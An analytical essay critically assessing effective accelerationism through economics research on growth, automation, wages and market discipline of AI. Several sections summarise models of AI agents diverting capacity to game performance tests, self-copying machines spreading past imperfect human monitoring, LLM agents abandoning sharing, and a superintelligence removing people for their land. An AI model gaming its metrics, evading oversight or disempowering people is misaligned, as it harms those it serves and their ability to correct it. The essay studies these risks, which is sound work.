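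Easterlin and several colleagues replied in 2010 that happiness rises and falls with the economy over a few years, but the link disappears over ten years or more. In China, his most striking example, output per person grew at least fourfold between 1990 and 2010, but life satisfaction fell for the first decade or so and then only roughly recovered. Easterlin blamed the loss of secure jobs and of the benefits that state companies used to provide.

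The dispute is hard to settle partly because the expected effect is small. In Stevenson and Wolfers's data, doubling income goes with a rise in satisfaction of about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). At 2 percent growth, a country's income takes 35 years to double. A rise in unemployment or a new survey question could easily hide an improvement that slow. People may also change what they mean by "very happy" as their expectations rise.

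Later work has mostly weakened the idea that extra money stops making people happier above a certain income. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found in 2023 that happiness keeps rising with income for most people, and levels off above about $100,000 a year only among the unhappiest fifth or so. But they compared richer people with poorer ones, so they did not test whether people become happier when a whole country gets richer.

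Stevenson and Wolfers seem to be right that richer countries are happier, and comparison with neighbours can't explain this. The benefit of further growth to countries that are already rich is much less certain. By the same figures, someone who goes from $1,000 a year to $2,000 gains as much happiness as someone who goes from $50,000 to $100,000, so it matters a great deal who gets the extra money.

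### Would you pay for TikTok not to exist?

GDP counts what people pay for, so it misses most of the value of free products. In 2019 Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked a large sample of Americans how much money they would want to give up online services for a year. The median answer was about $17,500 for search engines, $8,400 for email, $3,600 for online maps and $320 for social media. Most of these choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that GDP has missed a large benefit.

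A price of this kind can mislead if a product harms people who don't have it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied this with more than 1,000 American college students, some of whom could be paid to close their accounts for four weeks. Each student named a price for giving up a platform alone, then another for giving it up together with every other participant at their university.

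| Average value to users of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If they alone quit | $55 | $47 |
| If the other students have been asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| If everyone taking part quits together | −$24 | −$6 |

The minus signs mean that users would on average pay for everyone to quit. The difference between $55 and −$24 implies that being without TikTok while everyone else has it feels about $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. Someone can therefore rationally choose the app and still wish it didn't exist. Andreessen argues that a sale happens only if both sides benefit, but here a user benefits only compared with being left out. Students who didn't use the platforms wanted them gone even more. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that including these students raises the average payment to $43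 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, and students put a large positive value on keeping them even when everyone would quit together. So the negative figures for social media probably don't come from a general dislike of phones or technology companies.

The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram: 60 percent of TikTok users would pay to leave together with other users, compared with 46 percent of Instagram users. But when asked directly, only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users. About half of the people who started the surveys declined to join the part with money at stake, and students may not resemble older users. Still, a company in this market can gain customers by making life worse for people who don't use its product. One example from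 the study is the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone, which many American teenagers find embarrassing.

### Pushing a proxy too far

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. GDP is an example. In 2022 Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of countries' lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent.

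Even an accurate measure can mislead if people pursue it hard enough. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a machine that follows a fixed goal, and illustrates it with a website that recommends articles and videos. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and the well-being of the community, but tells the machine to maximize only the first two. The site's space and its users' attention are limited, so the squares of the four scores can total at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and variety and well-being each start at 7.

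| Revenue and engagement, each | Variety and well-being, each | Score the machine maximizes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine makes things better, because the site had too little of what the machine maximizes. An observer who judged it by these early results would trust it completely. After that, each gain is smaller and does more harm. The last step raises the machine's score by only 1 percent but destroys all the variety and well-being that remain.

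The theorem covers any goal that leaves out something people value. It shows that the machine will eventually make the world as bad as we care to specify if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad, which is usually true when people want some of everything. Second, at least one of the things left out must be able to get bad enough.

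A proxy can also fail by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a machine that can reach its goal through a useful intermediate state. If its proxy gives even a small reward for that state, the policy that scores best on the proxy may be to stay there forever. GDP has a mild form of this flaw because it counts investment, which is valuable mainly for what people can consume later. In Jones and Klenow's figures, China consumed only 66 percent of its income, compared with 90 percent in the United States, and this difference alone lowered China's welfare by about 27 percent relative to its income.

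An accelerationist can fairly reply that the theorem assumes fixed resources, while technology creates more. If the limit in the example rises from 100 to 400, the machine can drive variety and well-being to zero and still produce a true value of 28, well above the original 16. But this result depends on adding the four scores together, which lets enough revenue make up for any loss. If people can't do without one of the things left out, such as a stable climate, no amount of growth in the others will compensate them for losing it.

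### Who corrects the measure?

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the machine's goal, but societies change what is profitable all the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can keep making things better by regularly switching the goal to whatever people currently care about most. This works only if the machine does not waste the things left out of its goal, change the world faster than people can react, or stop them from changing the goal. They also consider a machine that must leave everything outside its goal unchanged, much as a law might cap pollution.

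A market doesn't reliably meet these conditions. Wasting steel raises a company's costs and puts it at a disadvantage against competitors, but polluting the air doesn't when polluting is free. E/acc supporters want change to come as fast as possible, which leaves people less time to react. Companies also spend a lot of money lobbying against rules that would make their products less profitable.

Both welfare theorems also assume that people's tastes are fixed, or at least that sellers don't shape them. Perrier calls the unpriced harm of changing what someone else wants a "manipulation externality". Victims of pollution can still judge that they are worse off, but someone whose tastes a recommendation system has gradually changed may sincerely report being satisfied. Advertisers have long tried to change people's tastes, with mixed success, but an AI system that adapts to each user could be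 much better at it.

Planners use proxies too, and theirs have often been worse. Andreessen cites the Aral Sea, which Soviet officials largely dried up by diverting its rivers to grow cotton. The plan's targets included cotton but not fish, and the people who lived by the sea couldn't sue the ministry or vote it out. American industry also did great damage, but voters and courts could restrain it. Since Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, American emissions of the most common air pollutants have fallen by more than three quarters while the economy has roughly quadrupled.

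Growth has therefore been a good proxy for welfare over the past two centuries, especially in poor countries, but a much rougher one in countries that are already rich. It has tracked welfare best where governments paid for public health and schools, and where people harmed by a profitable activity could get the rules changed. Growth also helped pay for these institutions, many of which are expensive.

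Even in a democracy, the correction can take decades. Public health experts warned in 1925 that leaded petrol could poison people. The United States started to phase it out in the 1970s and didn't ban it for road vehicles until 1996. For about forty years, the companies that made and sold the lead additive paid for most of the research on its safety.

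## Would the process still serve people if it no longer needed their work?

People can correct a harmful industry partly because companies and governments depend on their work and taxes. A company without staff can't produce anything, and a government that ruins its taxpayers soon runs short of money. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end this dependence, and that people could then lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebelled.

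Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to the economy, the state and culture. Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make things people want because workers spend their wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Income and payroll taxes on individuals supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue, and a ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to do it. Ideas and customs have so far spread through human minds, so those that quickly ruin their believers tend to die out. People influence all three directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because they are hard to replace.

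AI that does the same work for less money would remove that second kind of influence, even if nobody intended it to. A company that keeps its human staff may lose customers to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has a reason to listen to them before it listens to voters. The losses also reinforce each other, since people without wages have less to spend on political campaigns, while companies can use their profits to change the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become irreversible even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

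### A resource curse without the oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI to oil. Some oil-rich countries have unusually bad governments, and a common explanation is that rulers who can sell oil don't need healthy, educated taxpayers. In Equatorial Guinea, oil raised average income close to the level of some European countries while much of the population stayed poor. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from machines to lose interest in people in the same way.

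*Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to the founders of Mechanize, accepts much of their determinism but draws a conclusion from it similar to Drago and Laine's. It argues that if the way a society produces things shapes how it treats people, a government that doesn't need its citizens' labour has less reason to treat them well.

The comparison with oil is open to dispute. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data going back as far as 1800, found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals had not generally made countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the effect does appear after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep most of the money. Norway avoided the problem. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

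Qatar poses another problem for the theory. The state needs little work from its citizens, who make up about a tenth of the population, yet it looks after them generously. It depends heavily on migrant workers but gives them few rights. Pensioners in rich democracies also live fairly well without working, because they vote and the law entitles them to a pension. So a secure claim on income can matter more than being useful. But Qatari citizens and pensioners are minorities supported by other people's work, and no country has tested what happens to such claims when almost nobody's work is worth paying for.

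Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argued that the outcome described in *Gradual Disempowerment* seems implausible if developers can cheaply make each AI do what its user wants. People would then have extremely capable AI advisers that could warn them they were losing control and help them prevent it. This is a good objection for people who own property or have a vote that counts, but a weaker one for people who have neither. Even a well-advised company may have to automate if its competitors do.

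### What comparative advantage guarantees

Andreessen writes in his manifesto that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment" in a properly free market, whatever the level of technology. To see what comparative advantage does guarantee, suppose a machine is better than a person at two jobs.

| Output per hour | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Pages translated | 100 | 1 |
| Rooms cleaned | 5 | 2 |

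The machine gives up 20 pages of translation for every room it cleans, while the person gives up only half a page. If machines are scarce and a page sells for $1, a machine can earn $100 an hour by translating, so its owner won't let it clean for less than $20 a room. A person can charge slightly less than that and earn almost $40 an hour.

But suppose anybody can get another machine for $1 an hour. Competition pushes the price of translating a page down to 1 cent and the price of cleaning a room down to 20 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in cleaning, which pays them 40 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for translating. They can still find work through trade, as Andreessen says they will, but a ten-hour day pays only $4, which isn't enough to live on if food and shelter cost $10 a day.

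The result therefore depends on whether machines stay scarce. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith argued that they might, because there will never be enough computing power for everything people want AI to do. He accepted that AI could still make people poorer by outbidding them for energy, and suggested that governments could limit AI's energy use.

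A good objection to the $10 figure is that if people can grow food and build houses as they do now, they could ignore the machines, trade with each other and live as well as before. That works unless the machines' owners also want the land and energy those people use. If a farmer rents a field for $200 a year and a data centre operator offers the landlord $5,000, the farmer has to leave. Something similar happened to horses and mules, whose number on American farms fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. They could still pull ploughs, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them, and they had no land of their own to live on.

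Andreessen also argues that technology must raise wages because it raises productivity. Technology has raised wages for most of the past two centuries. But an employer pays for what one more worker would add, and that can fall even while average output per worker rises. A warehouse with 100 robots and two guards has very high output per worker, though a third guard would add almost nothing.

### Wages when machines can do everything

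Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the path to full automation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by the computing power they require, and machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, but the growing stock of machines raises wages by making those tasks more valuable. Wages can keep rising if there are some tasks machines can never do. If machines can eventually do everything, wages may rise for years and then collapse, possibly before machines have taken over the last task.

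Pascual Restrepo studied the end of that path in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He concludes that wages will settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. This needn't mean poverty, because an hour of human work frees computing power that may be worth a lot in other uses. But labour's share of income approaches zero. If four billion workers share the economy with computers that do the work of another billion, the workers earn 80 percent of total income. Once the computers do the work of a trillion people, the workers earn 0.4 percent, even if nobody has taken a pay cut.

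American data for late 2026 show no collapse in employment. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, although HRD America reported that hiring had stalled and employers had cut 6,000 jobs overall.

If wages become a tiny share of income, people's incomes will depend almost entirely on who owns the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that inequality could then grow almost without limit, because rich people save more and often earn better returns. Suppose investments return 10 percent a year. Someone who starts with $1 million and reinvests everything has $17.4 million after 30 years. Someone who starts with $100,000 and has to spend half the return has $432,000, so the richer person has gone from having 10 times as much to having 40 times as much. Trammell and Patel favour heavy international taxes on capital. Their argument requires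 machines to replace workers almost completely, because as long as machines still need workers, adding machines tends to raise wages and lower the return on machines.

### How prices discipline an AI agent

Owning machines helps people only if the machines do what their owners want. Effective accelerationists expect competition to ensure this. In a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Guillaume Verdon argued that people and companies won't put money into AI that harms them, so the market will favour useful AI.

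Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements has tested a version of this idea mathematically. In the model of Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, each company gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for the company's real work and diverts the rest, for example to passing performance tests without solving the problem its owner cares about. The agent values the company's profit, but it also values its score. The owner knows this and still can't control how the agent uses the capacity. An agent that diverts anything will do so until

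mR = ψ/(b₀ + b)

R is the profit from one more unit of useful work, and m is the share of that profit the company expects to keep. The capacity the agent diverts is b, the weight it gives its score is ψ, and b₀ controls how quickly further diversion becomes less attractive.

In this model, prices restrain diversion indirectly, by lowering people's wages. If all the agents divert more, companies have less AI doing useful work alongside their employees, so they want fewer employees, and wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI raise R, which draws agents back to useful work.

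Shared risk weakens the discipline. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of a disaster that hits every company, and cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as the kind of event that could cause one. The disaster destroys income but not the agents' scores. If agents expect a lot of diversion elsewhere, they expect their own companies to keep less of their profit, so m falls and the test scores become more attractive. Each agent then diverts more, which makes the expectation come true. An expectation of little diversion is also self-fulfilling, because useful work then pays well.

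In Pinter's illustration, where a disaster destroys 99 percent of income, the same economy can settle in either of two states. The figures below follow from the equations.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of a disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion | 99% | 66% |
| Average income left for people, compared with no diversion | 86% | 1.5% |

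Expected diversion also has an unstable balance at 35 percent. If it starts slightly above that level, it moves toward the bad state, and if it starts slightly below, it moves toward the good one. If the agents' concern for their scores rose by about 18 percent, only the bad state would remain. People would then have to reduce that concern to about 27 percent below its original level to make the bad state impossible, so it is much easier to stay out of the bad state than to escape it.

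Pinter chose these numbers to show that two stable states are possible, not that they are likely. For more realistic values, he asked four language models, three times each. Their central estimates each produced only one stable state, in which agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity and the yearly chance of a disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. Language models are not ideal judges of their own misbehavior. Some of their more pessimistic scenarios also put the chance of a disaster as high as 83 percent.

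### Too much AI or too little

Even when diversion is low, companies may install the wrong amount of AI. When they all expand, they increase the shared risk and bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. Each company is too small to cause either effect alone, so it ignores both. In one of Pinter's examples, companies install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people.

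With two industries, investment can also be too low. Suppose software agents divert 61 percent of their capacity, while agents that help make electronic devices divert almost none. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices. Software then becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which draws some software agents back to useful work. The device makers gain nothing from this improvement, so they invest less than would be best for everyone.

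A government that wanted to help by charging only one industry would have to choose carefully. In this example, a small charge on AI capacity in software makes people better off, and the same charge on devices makes them worse off. But a small charge on both also helped in all 27 versions that Pinter tried, and officials wouldn't need to know which industry was which. Companies could also spend slightly less on AI and slightly more on checking its work, which raises welfare in the model if they all do it together.

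Pinter's model also separates two things that e/acc tends to treat as one. When AI takes over more tasks, so that the share still requiring people falls from 65 to 55 percent, output rises by 5 percent and diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 percent of capacity. Wages fall by 11 percent. The agents serve their owners better while workers become poorer. (This holds installed capacity fixed, and if companies respond by installing more AI, diversion may rise again.)

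Many independent agents aren't always safer than one agent that controls many companies. The single agent has a reason to divert more, because diversion lowers its companies' wage bills. But it also bears more of the shared risk it creates, which small agents ignore, and either effect can be stronger.

The decisive assumption is that every agent always puts some weight on its owner's profit. An agent that gave weight only to its score would divert everything, whatever happened to prices.

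Market discipline also requires customers who buy what they want, and AI may do much of the buying. If AI shoppers make independent mistakes that average out, prices in a large market will still reflect what people want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that prices may not do so if the mistakes share a bias. For example, if most households use the same shopping assistant and it slightly favors one marketplace, companies will compete to match what the assistant favors.

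### Machines that make machines

Pinter holds the agents' goals fixed. If AI systems build or train other AI systems, competition can also change which goals are common. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a machine that copies itself up to a number set in its software, and then makes goods for people. Ideally it makes exactly one copy, which replaces it, and devotes the rest of its output to people. Copying errors occasionally produce a machine that makes slightly more than one copy.

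If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can keep machines that copy themselves too much from taking over. The price of those machines falls to zero, and companies stop giving them the electricity to make extra copies. If buyers can't tell machines apart, all machines get the same electricity and the faster copiers spread. A variant that starts as one machine in a million and makes 1.01 copies for every one the original type makes would catch up with the original after about 1,400 generations.

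Ely and Szentes prove that if monitoring is even slightly imperfect, the only stable outcome in their model is one in which machines make only machines and people get nothing to consume. People still control the electricity, but they can't tell which machines to unplug. This happens because, as a deviation gets smaller, the market's ability to punish it shrinks faster than the advantage it brings. To illustrate, suppose that a machine making an extra fraction d of a copy gains d in growth and loses 10d² because buyers sometimes notice and pay less. A machine with d = 0.2 gains 0.2 and loses 0.4, so it dies out. One with d = 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.001, so it spreads.

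This result assumes that machines pass on their own software, errors included, without anyone choosing the next generation. *The Selfish Machine* objects that human selection of AI is more like animal breeding. Breeders have made dogs more docile, and AI developers can likewise choose obedient systems, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish ones. This holds while people make the choice and can see the trait they are choosing, but it becomes less true as AI systems do more of the training of their successors. *The Selfish Machine* agrees that AI which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

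### Beer for the humans

AI systems might also police each other. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tests this by putting language-model agents in charge of 100 imaginary farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm can make beer only by trading with a farm of the other kind. Each agent decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion, and it revises its written principles after every round. Farms that invest more take over more of the farms that close and pass on their principles to them.

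A farm that gives away half its beer expands half as fast as one that keeps everything, so competition favors farms that share less. Chassang tried four sets of starting principles, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each.

| Starting principles | Beer made | Beer sent to humans | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share half and trade with anyone | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Share half and boycott farms that don't share | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
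| Also boycott farms that don't boycott others | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Boycott strictly only while sharing is common | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

Boycotts helped, but sharing declined under every set of principles. Under the first three, sharing had fallen to about 6 percent by the last 20 rounds. The language model weakened the principle of sharing, added conditions to it or replaced it with advice about seeds, but rarely deleted it outright.

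The strict boycott fails because sharing puts its supporters at a disadvantage. Suppose a third of the farms are selfish, and each group trades only with its own kind. A sharing farm finds a partner two thirds of the time and keeps half its beer, so it invests a third on average. A selfish farm finds a partner only a third of the time but keeps everything, so it also invests a third. Once selfish farms exceed a third of the population, they grow faster. In the simplified version of the model, with only these two types and very rare changes of principle, the long-run share of sharing farms is

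(1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)]

where s is the share of beer that goes to humans and N is the number of farms. With ten farms and s at one half, this is about 0.2 percent.

The most successful principles are more flexible. In theory, farms that wait for a large enough majority before they share with humans and boycott can dominate at least half the time. While outnumbered, they behave like selfish farms, so humans have to go without for the arrangement to survive.

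Chassang assumes that agents can read each other's principles before they trade, and that no farm can make beer alone. Real companies keep secret much of what guides their AI, and a large company could own both kinds of farm. The simulation also changed principles very often to save time, so 100 rounds shouldn't be read as 100 years. But the simulation is a useful test of e/acc's claim because the agents compete freely and start out wanting to help people. A rule about whom they may trade with slows the decline, and that rule restricts competition.

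### Would a hostile superintelligence trade with people?

The economist Thompson (2026) makes the most optimistic argument of this kind in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper starts with an AI that places no value on human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. It will buy the zinc if people can credibly threaten a punishment that outweighs what it would gain by stealing.

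Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. If it has rivals and people can move, it still has to limit what it takes, or people will leave and produce for a competitor. If it has no rivals, it has an interest in keeping people productive, much as a dictator who expects to stay in power does better by taxing the population than by looting it. If it would rather loot, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it would have to pay for them in advance. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish or escape and that cares little about the future.

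Whether an AI gains more by taxing people or by seizing what they produce depends on how much it values future income. Suppose people would produce 100 a year if the AI took nothing, and a 50 percent tax would halve their output. The AI would then collect 25 a year. It could instead seize 100 once and get nothing afterwards. It does better with the tax if it values income next year at more than 75 percent of the same income today.

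All of this assumes that people produce something the AI can't get more cheaply in another way. That seems doubtful for a superintelligence, which could presumably build machines to mine zinc. Suppose the land and energy that people use would bring it 40 a year if machines used them instead. It would gain more by removing people than by taxing them, and the more it cared about the future, the more the extra 15 a year would be worth to it. Competition between superintelligences would offer people little protection, because the rivals would want the land and energy, not the people, and people couldn't threaten any of them by refusing to work.

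## Does refusing to steer give up human choice?

People who can no longer bargain by withholding their work can still vote, sue and pass laws. They can use those powers to steer technology, and critics accuse effective accelerationists of asking them to give that up. Some critics say accelerationists confuse what the universe favours with what people ought to want. Others say that refusing to steer hands public decisions to the rich and a few companies, or lets everyone drift into a way of life that nobody chose.

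### What the universe favours

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord want to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean a physical tendency toward civilizations that capture more energy. In 1740, the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality would explain how things are and then, without warning, start saying how they ought to be. The same gap appears here, because facts can't establish what people should do without a premise about what is good or right. The missing premise is that people should help bring about whatever physics makes likely.

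A reader commenting under the Notes shows how odd that premise is by imagining a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because it is the will of the universe that the nutrients in her body feed younger living things. Jezos and bayeslord could answer that the tendency they mean favours intelligence and growth, not decay. But physics makes both growth and decay likely, so they need some other reason to prefer growth.

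The English biologist T. H. Huxley answered a similar argument in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. Some of his contemporaries thought the struggle for existence would improve society because it had produced admirable plants and animals. Huxley replied that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do, and that moral progress depends on "combating" the natural process. He also denied that the fittest are always the best. *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* (The Spectator, May 1893) repeats his example of a new ice age, in which the fittest plants might be stunted, humble ones. *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* (The New Atlantis, 2015) quotes an earlier essay in which Huxley wrote that society differs from nature in having "a definite moral object".

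The American philosopher John Dewey replied in 1898, in an essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*. He pointed out that Huxley had accepted that morality is part of the natural process, much as a governor, the device that controls a steam engine's speed, is part of the engine. This weakens Huxley's contrast between nature and morality, but it doesn't help e/acc. If morality is natural, a safety law is as natural as a start-up, so the will of the universe gives no reason to prefer the start-up.

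In 1903 the English philosopher G. E. Moore offered a test for claims that goodness is some natural property. If "good" just meant "captures more energy", asking whether a future that captures more energy is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, and it clearly isn't. Philosophers disagree about how much this proves, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it is. Chemists settled that question by showing that H₂O explains how water behaves. E/acc would similarly have to show that capturing energy explains what people recognise as good.

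Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Jezos account, tried to do something like this in an interview that the physicist Steve Hsu released on his podcast *Manifold* in July 2026. Verdon calls suffering "not even an objective thing" in physics and prefers to judge civilizations by the Kardashev scale, which measures how much energy they use. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, the score is

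K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10

where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a score of 0.73. If machines replaced every human being and used twice as much energy, the score would rise to 0.76.

Verdon compares people who find this insufficiently human to people who yelled at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. But Galileo corrected a mistake about the Earth's position, and no measurement can show in the same way what is worth wanting. Verdon also argues that pleasure and pain evolved as rough signals of survival and reproduction, so it is better to aim at survival directly. Sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, yet people who use contraception aren't confused about what they want. He says people would already be immortal "if that were evolutionarily optimal". The same reasoning would count against spectacles, and Verdon himself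 supports research into extending life.

Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" applies equally to the critics. Their claim that people should control their own future also needs a moral premise, though far more people accept it. The objection is therefore serious for the Notes but hardly affects Andreessen, because he argues that technology makes people better off, and nearly everyone already thinks that matters.

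### Who decides instead

In Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025), former technology executive Mike Brock argues that if people believe technology follows a fixed path, they will see no point in debating it, and a small, self-appointed elite will make the decisions. He doesn't oppose new technology, but he wants its development to depend on public accountability and consent.

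Brock also calls the movement fascist, but his evidence is weak. Three of the passages he quotes from Andreessen's manifesto don't appear in it. Andreessen does paraphrase the Futurist manifesto of Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who later supported Mussolini, but he also names authoritarianism as an enemy and wants liberal democracies to be strong.

The technology writer Molly White finds it suspicious that Silicon Valley's philosophies tend to make their followers rich. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she also argues that e/acc can justify nearly any course of action. The first point doesn't refute e/acc, because people can profit from a true belief. The second is stronger, because a company whose product harms people today can always say that the benefits of faster progress will eventually outweigh the harm. Andreessen promises higher wages and lower prices, and Verdon wants more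 energy and intelligence, so Mother Jones's similar description of e/acc as "outcome neutral" isn't quite right. But the manifesto and the Notes don't name any result that would be a reason to slow down.

Verdon shares some of the critics' fear of a small elite. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power, because a company or country far ahead of the rest could predict and dominate them. He accuses Anthropic of trying to build a single dominant AI "even though that's not what the market wants". Yet Anthropic's customers and investors have paid for its rapid growth, so the market has largely produced what Verdon objects to. He hopes engineers will correct it voluntarily by publishing open-source models and joining rival laboratories, but that may not be enough when training a leading model costs billions of dollars.

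### When an option becomes a requirement

In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Langdon Winner used the term "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking, for the way societies drift into technologies with unplanned side effects. In his view, a new technology can resemble a new law because it sets the terms on which people live for decades, yet people often adopt it without the debate that usually precedes a law.

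Munger gives cars and social media as examples. At first people could choose whether to use them, but eventually they had to. He concludes that anyone who wants to be free to refuse AI in ten years has to act now, together with others. He suggests banning language models from calling themselves "I", partly to prove that people can still make such a rule.

This can happen without anybody making a mistake. Suppose 1,000 people commute on a bus that costs $3,000 a day to run, so each pays $3. Driving costs $6 but is more convenient. Commuters value that convenience differently, with their values spread evenly from nothing to $4 a day.

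At first, 250 people value the convenience at more than the extra $3, so they buy cars. With 750 passengers left, the fare has to rise to $4, which persuades another 250 to drive. With 500 left, it rises to $6, the same as driving, so the rest leave too. Although everyone chose sensibly at each step, 750 of the 1,000 are now worse off than when they all took the bus, and commuters lose an average of $1 a day. No single commuter can bring the bus back by deciding to take it.

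A charge of $1 a day on driving would have kept everybody on the bus. It would also have cost the 250 keenest drivers an average of 50 cents a day by stopping them from driving, which they were willing to pay for. So the charge, which e/acc's critics would call collective choice, lets other people decide how a quarter of the town travels.

An accelerationist can add that somebody might have started a cheaper minibus service, and that a town that taxed the first cars to save its buses might never have learned what cars were good for. These are good reasons to be careful with such taxes, but they don't show that the town chose to lose its bus.

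### Millions of buyers

E/acc's best reply to the charge of abdication is that markets let millions of people make their own choices every day. The economist James Buchanan argued in 1954 that a market has an important advantage over an election, because other people can't outvote a buyer. If 5 percent of people in a town want a vegetarian restaurant, they will probably get one, even though they would lose a vote to choose a single menu for the whole town.

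The advantage is real, but only for things that people can have separately. Somebody who buys a chatbot chooses the product but not who is liable when it causes harm, and nothing their neighbour buys can ensure that nobody uses AI to attack the local hospital. Verdon compares people who fear AI to investors who never get rich because they keep their money out of the stock market. But those investors also avoid most of the losses when share prices collapse, whereas declining to use AI doesn't protect anyone from an AI disaster.

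Verdon said that people were free not to accelerate but that those who accelerated would leave them behind, and Hsu remarked that they could always join the Amish. The Amish are a good example for advocates of steering, because they decide as a community which machines to accept. They also rely on government exemptions, without which it would be much harder to live as they do. Congress exempted them from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

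Andreessen insists in his manifesto that people are "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". But he also calls it "undoubtedly true" that machines take choices away by making decisions for us. He thinks the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for this loss. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he still expects AI to expand what people can do.

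For much of the past two centuries he has been right about this trade. A washing machine frees somebody from hours of scrubbing, and few people miss the choices that came with washing by hand. But more freedom in private life can't always replace a say in public decisions. A rich citizen of a dictatorship may have a huge choice of goods and holidays but no right to object to a new road through their house. The trade also works only for people who share in the abundance.

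Andreessen calls his philosophy "material", not political, and says abundance opens up space for politics. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and seems to be right. Andreessen's manifesto opposes trust and safety work, sustainability goals and the precautionary principle, so he is taking a side on what governments should do. If technology shapes how people live as much as he believes, politics that left technology alone would have little of importance to decide.

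### Who would do the steering?

Accelerationists also reply that steering by "society" always means some people steering others. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, one of the movement's founders described the alternative to e/acc as destroying the techno-capital machine and giving control to "a few hall monitors".

In the *Manifold* interview, Hsu and Verdon develop this into an argument about world government. If one country restricts AI, others will overtake it, so the restriction has to be worldwide. Enforcing it would mean controlling every computer and every person in a basement, and banning whole branches of knowledge. Whoever had that much power could rule everyone else. Even if the first people in charge were honest, Verdon says, the power would attract dishonest people, who would need to capture only one organization. He accepts that most people who worry about AI mean well,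 but expects someone more ruthless to take over what they build.

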